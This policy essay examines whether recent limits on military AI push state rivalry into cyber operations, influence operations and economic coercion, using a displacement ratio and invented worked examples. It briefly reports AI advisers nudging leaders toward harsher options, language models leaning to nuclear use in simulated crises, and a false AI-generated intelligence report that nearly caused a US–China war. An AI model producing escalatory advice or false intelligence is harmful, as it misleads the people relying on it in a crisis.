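# Would limits on military AI push rivalry into cyber operations, propaganda and economic pressure?

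## Existing limits on military AI and what displacement means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, suggest targets and steer drones, and some are building weapons that can find and attack a target on their own. Governments have argued for more than a decade over limits on such weapons, and since 2024 they have reached a few loose understandings about the most dangerous military uses of AI. A limit here means any rule, agreement or shared understanding that restrains a military use of AI, legally binding or not. The talks have been almost entirely about keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, large attacks and weapons that choose their own targets. The new limits barely cover the other ways these governments compete, which include breaking into each other's computer networks, spreading covert propaganda and cutting each other off from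 trade and technology.

Some people expect limits on weapons to push effort into whatever remains allowed. Others think hacking and propaganda are growing for separate reasons and would grow just as fast without limits. Still others accept that rivalry may shift this way and welcome it, because states that hack each other may be less likely to shoot at each other. Judging between these views requires knowing what the limits restrain and defining displacement precisely enough that evidence could show it hasn't happened.

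### The uses that cause most worry

Most lists of limits on military AI put nuclear weapons first. Their command, control and communications systems are the sensors, data links and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, described the fear that AI would push decisions about a response to "machine speed". The UN General Assembly, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), said that AI could distort the information decision-makers see, shorten the time they have to act, and produce false outputs that look sound. Any of these could make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

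Military AI can be dangerous even without control over nuclear launches. According to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an AI adviser may make leaders more likely to choose harsher options; some language models, including China's DeepSeek, have tended toward nuclear use in simulated crises. An AI that analyzes intelligence or early-warning data may also report a threat that does not exist. The same analysis mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

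Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon system, it uses sensors and a stored description of the target to select and attack targets on its own. The operator may not know what it will hit, or when, or where. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, this is hard to reconcile with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator picks the target, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The UN human rights office is also concerned that armed groups and criminals will acquire lethal autonomous weapons.

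AI could also influence the decision to start or widen a large operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever it recommends. Liao also said that there are still no concrete scenarios for how an AI error would start or prolong a war, which seems right. So far, the case for these limits rests on plausible mechanisms, some simulations and a reported near miss, rather than a record of disasters.

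### Five limits since 2024

| Limit | What it restrains | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | None |
| UN Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | None; states may report voluntarily |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing directly | Voluntary | None |
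| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military operations without a human | No published text | None announced |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Nothing yet; experts are to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons | Open until at least 2028 | None yet |

When President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement was a real but narrow step, because it covers the decision itself and not the systems that inform it. Using AI to filter radar tracks or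 rank a president's options would be consistent with it as long as a person makes the final choice. The two leaders also spoke of developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which rules out no specific use.

In Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies under which such systems will never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Despite the word "demands", the Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations. The resolution provides for no inspectors and no duty to report. The Assembly only asks states to inform relevant forums voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

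The United Nations recorded 118 states in favour of the resolution, 44 abstentions and 9 votes against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of those nine have nuclear weapons, and the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, called it significant that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. These governments support human control in principle, at least in public, but declined to let the Assembly press it on them. The resolution itself cites the Lima statement and a French and British affirmation of a "long-standing policy" of human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution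 on military AI, which went through committee by 166 votes to 5.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject at the White House in September 2026. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in the preparatory talks, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a speech reported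 in Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Strictly speaking, none of this restrains military AI. The analysis in War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take so that they misread each other less often. The model for them is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Such measures can be useful in a crisis, but a government can abandon them with few consequences. Russia did so in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

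US officials now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House presented the new term as something the two leaders had agreed on. A Chinese spokesperson was less enthusiastic, saying that China respects the wording the American side has adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but in US government texts SI includes the software that armies already have.

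The term appears in the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. VOA reported that no statement released after the talks included the understanding, and its content is known from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent giving more than one rule. In one sentence Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

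The first promise, read literally, would forbid an autonomous drone from choosing a truck to hit, but the others would allow any number of drones to do so if a person had approved the offensive. "Involved" could describe a general who spends a day on a plan or one who spends ten seconds on it. Neither government has explained what counts as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out. The written product of that week was a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin, which promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

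Two days later, on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva told a group of government experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. The convention, a 1980 treaty, bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal; CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* described the likely result as a low common denominator. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. The United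 States and Russia opposed binding rules.

In September 2026, government experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for autonomous weapons: a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. The chair presented these elements at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At that meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The drafting also showed how thin the agreement was. The chair removed one paragraph because some delegations read the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).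 The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

### Cyber and influence operations fall outside

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often covert, to change what a foreign public or government believes or does. A government could comply with all five limits and still carry out as many cyber and influence operations as it liked.

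Cyberattacks appear in the Lima readout two paragraphs after the nuclear sentence, where Biden "raised deep concerns" about Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure. The Assembly lists "exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI systems in Resolution 80/23. The risk that someone will hack a nuclear command system is thus a reason to keep humans in control of it, but the hacking itself is not forbidden.

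The dialogue of September 2026 comes closest. Bessent said the next step would be protocols on uncontrollable AI agents and on cyber and biological threats from non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Those protocols would cover criminals and terrorists but not the two governments' own hackers. The governments could still use an incident channel to complain about each other's hacking, but the channel would not prohibit it. Washington and Moscow extended their nuclear-risk centres to cyber crises in 2013, and in October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

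A cyberattack that blacked out a country might count as a "major military operation" under the Shenzhen understanding, but even then the rule would only require a human to approve it. In the same interview, Bessent cited "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, and promised tighter limits on China's access to chips. In Geneva, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening, and included systems that only damage objects. It could be argued that this covers self-directing malware, but the argument looks hopeless because the draft placed the description, in brackets, within the scope of a convention on conventional weapons. Outside experts proposed limits on cyber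 operations in September 2026, but the five limits include no such restrictions.

### Displacement and its lookalikes

A channel is a way states compete. The channels that matter here are weapons, proxy war (fighting through local forces that an outside power supports), cyber operations, influence operations and economic coercion (using trade, finance or technology controls to weaken or pressure a rival). Displacement is activity that appears in one channel only because a limit restrains another.

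Most of the difficulty is in that last clause. Suppose a defence ministry shelves an autonomous strike programme to comply with a limit and moves its forty engineers to a hacking unit. The unit's growth is displacement if it would have stayed small without them. But if the unit already had the money and orders to hire forty people that year, and would have found them elsewhere, its growth is independent of the limit. An outsider who saw only the staff lists could not tell which had happened.

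Economists call two channels substitutes if a state uses one more when the other becomes harder to use or forbidden, and complements if using one more leads the state to use the other more as well. Displacement requires substitution, such as sabotaging a factory through its control software instead of striking it with a missile. Hacking an air-defence network so that a missile can get through complements the strike, so a limit that led to fewer missile strikes would also lead to less of this hacking. Two channels can be both substitutes and complements, so whether a limit on one increases use of the other overall depends on which effect is larger.

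Cheating differs from displacement because a state that cheats secretly continues what it promised to stop. The rivalry stays where it was, and the limit has failed. The two problems need different remedies, though people often conflate them as ways of getting around an agreement. Better inspection helps against cheating but not against displacement, where the state is keeping its word. The remedy for displacement, if there is one, is to widen the limit or make the activities it leaves unrestricted less attractive.

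The same distinctions apply inside a single channel when a treaty restricts one kind of weapon and leaves another alone.

### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio measures the size of displacement. It is the activity that a limit adds in unrestricted channels divided by the activity it removes in the limited one, with both in a common unit such as spending. If a limit removes 60 units of spending on autonomous weapons and causes 30 units of extra spending on cyber operations, the ratio is 30/60, or one half, which means that half of the removed spending has moved to cyber operations and the rest has stopped.

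A ratio of zero means that no activity moved to other channels. A ratio of one means that activity moved but the total stayed the same, and a ratio above one means that the total grew. The ratio can also be negative if the channels are mainly complements, because the limit then reduces activity in both.

"Adds" and "removes" are comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Here is the same example with the rest of the invented figures filled in.

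| Spending | Before the limit | Five years on, without it | Five years on, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Cyber operations | 50 | 80 | 110 |

The correct comparison is between the last two columns. Weapons spending is 60 lower than it would have been without the limit and cyber spending is 30 higher, so the ratio is 0.5, and total spending is 170 instead of 200. But only the first and last columns would appear in a budget. An analyst comparing those would see weapons spending fall by 40 and cyber spending rise by 60, calculate a ratio of 1.5, and report that the limit had made the rivalry bigger. The analyst would have attributed to the limit 30 units of cyber growth that would have happened anyway, and missed 20 units of weapons growth that the limit prevented.

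A before-and-after comparison can also miss displacement. If cyber spending had been about to fall and a limit on military AI kept it level, the comparison would show no displacement when there was some. Any estimate therefore needs evidence of what spending would have been without the limit. That evidence could come from the trend before the limit, similar states that never accepted it, or planning papers that record why officials moved the money. All of these sources are imperfect, and secrecy about cyber and influence budgets makes them less reliable.

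Spending is also a poor measure of harm. Thirty units spent on hacking might do far less damage than 60 spent on autonomous weapons, or more if the hacking hits a hospital network. The world could therefore become either safer or more dangerous at a ratio of one half.

If a state only promises to go on doing what it already does, the promise removes no activity, and the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The French and British affirmation is openly a promise of this kind. The Lima statement may be one too, since nothing public suggests that Washington or Beijing had been planning to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The Geneva experts have yet to begin drafting under their new mandate. If the five limits have so far removed little or nothing from any state's military programmes, there has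 been little to displace, and a rise in state hacking between 2024 and 2026 needs some other explanation.

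## The view that limits redirect rivalry

An agreement not to use one kind of weapon doesn't settle the dispute between two hostile governments, and they may trust each other no more than before. According to the view that limits redirect rivalry, each government will therefore look for another way to get what the weapon would have given it. Hacking, covert propaganda and economic pressure are the obvious candidates, because the limits agreed since 2024 barely cover them.

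Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, argued that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, it has to rest on a theory of why wars happen. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces disputes over what arms control is for to disagreement about the causes of war. Some people blame interest groups, others the weapons, and others the governments that hold them. A limit removes a reason to fight if the danger comes from a weapon, for example because each side fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack, but it leaves the motive in place if the danger comes from what a government wants.

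### Freed money, staff and laboratories

Green pointed out in *Economics of the Arms Race* (1983) that modern arms races absorb engineers, scientists, computer experts and research laboratories. When a limit stops a programme, these people are still employed and funded, so their managers have good reason to find them other work.

In 1981 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator built a formal model of this behaviour. In it, defence bureaus divide money between buying existing weapons and researching new ones. A treaty that caps existing weapons leaves less to buy, so research becomes the better use of the money. They proved two theorems on when such a treaty leads to new weapons technology and to higher military spending. They concluded that treaties like those from SALT, the Soviet–American missile talks of the 1970s, would generally speed up the race for better weapons, and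 could leave both countries less secure and spending more.

A hypothetical budget shows which kinds of conditions matter. A bureau spends 70 of its 100 units on missiles and 30 on research, and then a treaty caps missile spending at 40. If the legislature lets the bureau keep the freed 30 and the treaty doesn't limit research, research spending doubles to 60. If the legislature takes the 30 back, research stays at 30 and total spending falls to 70. Total spending rises above 100 only if the research produces a weapon the treaty doesn't cover and the legislature provides extra money to buy it.

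Green compared an arms race to a washtub in which the water level is the number of weapons and the temperature is their quality. A cap on numbers fixes the level, but the bureaus keep raising the temperature by improving the weapons.

Mackay (1981) called the model "ambitious and provocative" in a comment titled *Strategic arms limitation treaties and innovations in weapons technology*. Mackay also thought that political economy lacked a satisfactory account of how the executive, the legislature and the bureaucracy interact. That gap is serious for this argument, which depends heavily on whether the legislature takes the money back.

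Money sometimes leaves the military for good. American military spending fell from about 8.0 to 5.2 per cent of national product during the 1970s. Green attributed much of the real decline to the end of the Vietnam War, and reported that spending on health, education and income support had filled much of the gap in both developed and developing countries. Green also assumed that the engineers in arms programmes could have worked in civilian industry, which is certainly true of AI engineers.

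Switching from weapons to hacking a power company is also a bigger change than switching from one weapon to another. The American military's hackers belong to the same department that buys its weapons, so the department can shift money to them within one budget. But the Treasury runs sanctions and the Commerce Department runs export controls, and neither has much need for drone engineers. The staffing argument is therefore strongest for cyber operations and weakest for economic coercion.

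A government may also plan the shift in advance. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), some recent scholars think Washington used SALT to limit the number of Soviet weapons while leaving its own advantage in high technology unrestricted. A country with excellent hackers could have a similar reason to favour a limit on autonomous weapons.

Green expected disarmament agreements without legal enforcement to collapse as cartels do when their members cheat and start competing again. Redirected rivalry is more like what happens when cartel members keep their agreement on prices but compete on service.

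### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear strategists reached a similar conclusion without assuming that rivals have spare money. The stability-instability paradox is the claim that the safer two rivals feel from nuclear war, the freer they feel to fight at lower levels. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, found an early version in a 1954 essay by the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who thought the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and local aggression more likely.

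The political scientist Glenn Snyder worked out the logic in a 1965 essay. Jervis's 1984 summary, the best known, is that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes. Jervis credited Snyder with the paradox in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), although Kroenig and Trager noted in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015) that Snyder did not use the name.

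The reasoning starts with second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. When both rivals have it, a nuclear war would destroy them both, so neither can credibly threaten one over a small loss. Each can then make small gains at the other's expense fairly safely. Snyder wrote of "minor ventures" that the Soviet Union could undertake with impunity. In Krepon's account, the two arsenals "channeled" the superpowers into pursuits that seemed safer, such as proxy wars.

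Kroenig and Trager modeled the argument as a game between two states dividing something, such as territory. The dissatisfied state holds a share q. It would win a conventional war, and take everything, with probability p, which is larger than q. War reduces its payoff by c, so it wants to attack when p − c is greater than q. Once a conventional war has started, either side may launch a nuclear first strike, and the side that strikes first wins with probability b.

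If b is high for one side, that side will be tempted to strike, and the other, knowing this, will want to fire before it loses its weapons. Both can therefore foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so the dissatisfied state stays at peace. When b is low for both, that danger disappears, and the dissatisfied state attacks whenever its losses from war, c, would be small enough. With q at 0.4 and p at 0.6, for instance, it attacks when c is below 0.2. If c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it attacks one time in five, whereas it never attacks when b is high.

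An Indian committee described something like this after India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Krepon quotes its view that the tests had left room for conventional war "up to a given threshold", and the committee accused Pakistan of exploiting that room.

The paradox implies that a limit on military AI that made nuclear war less likely would make governments bolder elsewhere. This could happen even if the limit cancelled no programme and freed nobody to do other work, though the displacement ratio would then be undefined.

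However, the effect might be small. In Kroenig and Trager's model, once the dissatisfied state has little to gain from striking first, reducing that gain further changes nothing. The United States and Russia have had second-strike forces for decades, so one more safeguard on their launch systems may not free them to do much that they don't already do.

The limits on AI in nuclear command also mainly address accidents, while the model covers deliberate strikes. Jervis argued in 1988 that governments avoid sharp confrontations partly because events could get out of control. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* attributes the nuclear peace to the threat of unintended escalation, where escalation means a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope past a threshold that a participant considers significant. Fear of unintended escalation restrains small conflicts as well as large ones, so the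 paradox may exaggerate how free nuclear powers feel to act at lower levels. But if fear of an accident holds governments back, a limit that makes accidents less likely weakens that restraint, which gives the redirection view a new mechanism.

Reducing the danger of nuclear war might not increase conventional conflict. Kroenig and Trager pointed out that when nuclear war starts by chance, more danger can produce more conventional conflict, because the stronger state hesitates to press its advantage and provocation becomes more attractive to the weaker one. A limit that reduced the danger would then discourage the weaker state. Kroenig and Trager considered this an exception, but it could be an important one for limits meant mainly to prevent accidents.

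### Skills and computers that serve several channels

AI laboratories can change what they produce more easily than shipyards can. A shipyard that loses an order for battleships can build other ships, but it can't produce propaganda. The people who train a model to plan air strikes could train one to find flaws in software, and the same chips would run either. A general-purpose language model can both summarise intelligence and write fake comments in a foreign language.

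In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025), Plummer, a former US defence official, discussed the contest between states that falls short of open war. Plummer wrote that algorithms can already shape public opinion, disrupt markets and steer missiles, and that AI is a problem in this contest less because it is powerful than because it is "too portable". Plummer argued on moral grounds that models used to pick out enemy destroyers should not also be used to pick out voters, but did not predict that limits on military AI would redirect rivalry. Plummer proposed that the US government forbid itself some uses of AI, including large-scale deception and interference in other countries' elections.

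Some work on military AI doesn't transfer to cyber operations or propaganda. Software that recognises a tank in an infrared image is no help in breaking into a bank. Hackers also need to know the target's network, and propagandists need to know their audience. Still, an AI laboratory could probably move from weapons to hacking more easily than most arms makers could, which makes it more likely that limits would redirect rivalry.

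Portability can also weaken the case for displacement, because a limit frees only resources that were scarce. If a government can copy a model at almost no cost and has enough chips, its hackers could already use the model without waiting for the weapons programme to finish with it. If the weapons programme was funding the development of a model that the hackers also used, cancelling the programme would hurt the hackers too. The argument therefore works best for experienced engineers and scarce computing power, which two teams cannot use at the same time.

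### Cyber operations as the new outlet

Several writers now apply the paradox to hacking. In *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, Hu (2025), a US Army lieutenant, argued that cyber warfare has replaced minor physical conflict between nuclear powers. Hu predicted that it would become the "preferred medium of interstate conflict" because it is accessible, fast and unlikely to kill people. Hu expected most operations to stay below the level of armed conflict, because an attack on infrastructure that did physical damage would call for as much caution as a bombing.

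Leach (2018), in *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*, pictured conflict as a pyramid with nuclear war at the top and hacking near the bottom, where a state can act without seriously escalating. Leach reported statistical support for the idea, but the argument is about how often cyber incidents happen, and Leach had to use their severity as a stand-in. Lindsay and Gartzke also revisited the stability-instability paradox in *Coercion through Cyberspace*, and Leach quotes them as saying that cyber options "fill out the low end of the conflict spectrum".

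Some soldiers share this view. A 2026 podcast, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, featured Richard Clarke, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces. According to its summary, nuclear weapons push states towards proxy war, covert action and cyber operations, among other things. The episode drew on *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026), which found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were more likely to engage in indirect conflict, in which a state harms a rival covertly or through a third party. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) described cyber operations in calm periods as a "pressure-release valve".

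Some recent evidence does not fit this view. In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) examined three conflicts fought in 2025 that involved nuclear-armed or nuclear-backed states (the war between Israel and Iran, the clashes between India and Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine) and described a lowered threshold for conventional war. These governments have evidently not replaced missiles with hacking.

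A stronger objection is that cyber operations more typically complement other forms of power than replace them, as Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) themselves wrote in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. If so, a limit on weapons would tend to reduce hacking.

All these writers also begin with the nuclear bomb, which makes every direct fight more dangerous. A limit on autonomous weapons would leave the bomb, ordinary missiles and soldiers in place. Such a limit could push a state into hacking only if hacking could do part of the job the autonomous weapons would have done, and if the benefit outweighed the risk and expense.

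### A worked example

A small calculation shows how effective hacking has to be as a substitute for the limited weapon. Let x be a state's spending on the weapon and y its spending on cyber operations. Cyber spending is e times as effective as weapon spending, so the state's total power against its rival is x + ey. The state gains 20√(x + ey) and pays x + y. Because of the square root, each extra unit of power is worth less than the one before.

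When there is no limit and e is below 1, the state buys only the weapon (y = 0), because a unit of hacking costs the same and achieves less. One more unit of x adds about 10/√x to the gain and costs 1, so the state stops at x = 100, where the added gain equals the cost.

Now suppose a limit caps x at 40. The state can regain some of its lost power only by hacking. The first unit of cyber effort adds about 10e/√40, or 1.58e, and still costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if e is above √40/10, or about 0.63.

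At e = 0.5, the first unit of cyber operations adds 0.79, less than it costs, so the state does none. At e = 0.8, the first unit adds more than it costs. The state keeps adding units until the gain from another, 10 × 0.8/√(40 + 0.8y), falls to its cost of 1, which happens when y is 30 and total power is 64. The limit removes 60 units from the weapon and adds 30 to cyber operations, so the displacement ratio is one half. Total power falls from 100 to 64, and spending from 100 to 70.

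| Effectiveness of cyber (e) | Cyber effort under the cap | Displacement ratio | Total spending | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 12.9 | 0.21 | 52.9 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.5 | 70 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 45.6 | 0.76 | 85.6 | 81 |

The threshold also depends on how strict the limit is, and equals one-tenth of the square root of the cap. Under a mild cap of 81, effort shifts to hacking only if hacking is more than 0.9 times as effective as the weapon, while under a cap of 20 some effort shifts once hacking is more than 0.45 times as effective.

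Stricter limits can even be self-defeating by some measures. At e = 0.8, tightening the cap from 40 to 20 raises cyber effort from 30 to 55. Total power stays at 64 and spending rises to 75, so the stricter cap only replaces weapons with hacking. That may still be worthwhile if the weapon is much more dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the rivalry.

If AI raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, a cap of 40 that had previously redirected nothing would redirect half of what it removed. Both values of e are invented, and how much AI has actually improved hacking would have to be measured.

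### Full displacement and none

Two changes to the assumptions produce the extreme cases. In the first, the state has a fixed budget of 100 that it must spend on one channel or the other, like the bureau whose legislature never takes money back. If the weapon is capped at 40, the state spends the remaining 60 on cyber operations, however poor a substitute they are, so the displacement ratio is one. With e at 0.5, the state previously spent nothing on cyber operations, but it now spends 60 and ends up with total power of 70.

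At the opposite extreme, the two benefits simply add up, so the state gains 20√x + 10√y and still pays x + y. An extra unit of hacking now adds 5/√y whatever the state does about weapons, so the state chooses y = 25 with or without the cap, and the ratio is zero. Stealing industrial designs may be like this, because a stolen design is worth the same to the thief whether or not anyone limits drones.

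This version is more realistic in one respect, because the state hacks before any limit exists, as real states do. In the original example, the state never hacks without a limit if e is below 1, so the example can't explain today's cyber operations. Most governments probably hack for several reasons, and a weapons limit would strengthen some of them and weaken or not affect others.

The example leaves out propaganda, economic coercion and any measure of the harm done to other people. Real states also don't know e, can't hire a hacking unit overnight, and may fear retaliation, which would make y less attractive.

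The original formula's most important omission is the rival's response. The 20 represents how much the state wants power, which depends on what its rival does. If both sides keep to the limit, each faces fewer weapons and may want less power. Suppose the 20 falls to 15. With e at 0.8 and the cap at 40, the first unit of hacking then adds a benefit of only 0.95 and costs 1, so the state does no hacking and there is no displacement.

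But the rival may also turn to hacking, and the state may want more power in response. If the power it wants rises from 20 to 25, its cyber effort rises to 75 and the displacement ratio is 1.25. The state's total effort is then 115 with the limit, compared with 100 without it.

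## The view that cyber and influence operations grow for their own reasons

State hackers were stealing designs, sabotaging machinery and meddling in elections for years before Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and no limit on military AI pushed them into it. On this view, governments hack and spread propaganda because their rivals keep secrets, run industries and argue about politics online, and they will do more of it as more of life moves online. If hacking rose after a limit, the timing would be a coincidence and the displacement ratio would be close to zero.

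Past growth alone can't establish this, because a limit could still add to growth that would have happened anyway. The ratio is near zero only if a government that gives up the weapons would gain little from more hacking.

### Internet access as a common cause

The most direct statistical evidence comes from Kostyuk and Gartzke's *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024). They examined whether states hack instead of using force, hack in support of force, or do the two independently. Their data on cyber and conventional disputes followed the same rival states from 2000 to 2010. They chose rivals because such states are openly hostile but fight in some years and not in others.

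In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Kostyuk and Gartzke summarised results showing that states mostly engaged in cyber and conventional conflict independently, with only a few notable exceptions. But countries with more internet access had more cyber conflict, both as attackers and as targets, and less conventional conflict. Kostyuk and Gartzke call this "indirect substitution".

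People who hold this view explain the shift from conquest to cyber and influence operations by two changes that happened together. The internet made it cheap and fairly safe to steal technology, read a rival's plans and sway its public. Meanwhile, wealth came to depend more on skills and capital than on land, so conquest became less profitable. On this view, the decline of conquest didn't cause the growth of cyber and influence operations, so limiting military AI wouldn't in itself increase them.

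Invented figures show how this could mislead an analyst. Suppose a country has two cyber disputes and four military ones in a decade when 20 per cent of its people are online, then eight cyber disputes and one military one in a decade when 80 per cent are. It looks as if six cyber disputes replaced three military ones. Yet if a treaty had abolished the military disputes while access stayed at 20 per cent, the country would still have had two cyber disputes. The displacement ratio would be zero, even though cyber disputes rose as military ones fell.

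The summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it can't be used to estimate the ratio. Internet access also may not explain what is happening now. Kostyuk and Gartzke acknowledged that North Korea is one of the most active attackers despite having very little access. Most people in rich countries were online years ago, so access there can't rise much further, and any later growth in their governments' hacking must have another cause. No treaty took conventional force away from these rivals between 2000 and 2010, so the data show how states combine two tools when both are available, which doesn't establish what they do after giving one up.

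### Different jobs for hackers and soldiers

Kostyuk and Gartzke also gave a simpler reason for hacking to be independent of force, which is that the two achieve different things. Hackers can read a mayor's email, for example, but they can't take a town as an army can.

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, developed this point after a year as a scholar-in-residence at the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Rovner defines an intelligence contest as having five parts. Rivals race to collect better information and to exploit it. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and they sabotage each other's capabilities. They also put assets in place to collect intelligence if a conflict comes. Unlike military competition, which is mostly open and can be settled by war, an intelligence contest is secret and has no clear end.

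Rovner concluded that "no combination of threats and promises" will stop a rival's intelligence service from collecting information. If that is right, a promise about autonomous weapons won't either. The size of the intelligence contest depends on who the rivals are. American intelligence lost its main target when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the contest resumed as Russia and China rebuilt their power and invested in hacking. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Fischerkeller and Harknett disagreed with Rovner's school about how much states can gain from cyber operations, but noted that both schools think states have incentives to conduct more of them.

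Rovner's argument poses a problem for the view that limits on military AI leave hacking unchanged. None of the five limits provides for inspectors, so a government that wants to know whether its rival is complying will have to spy. Hacking a laboratory to check on a limit counts as displacement, because it would not happen without the limit. It may also be the most useful kind of displacement, since it could catch cheating.

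In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explained why hacking is usually a poor replacement for force. He classed it as subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in a system to make it work against its owner. The attacker must find a flaw, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the system and keep that control until the damage is done. If the victim notices too early, the operation usually fails.

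Cyber attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Causing more damage requires entering more systems, or more sensitive ones, which makes discovery more likely. Better control takes longer preparation and usually means a smaller attack.

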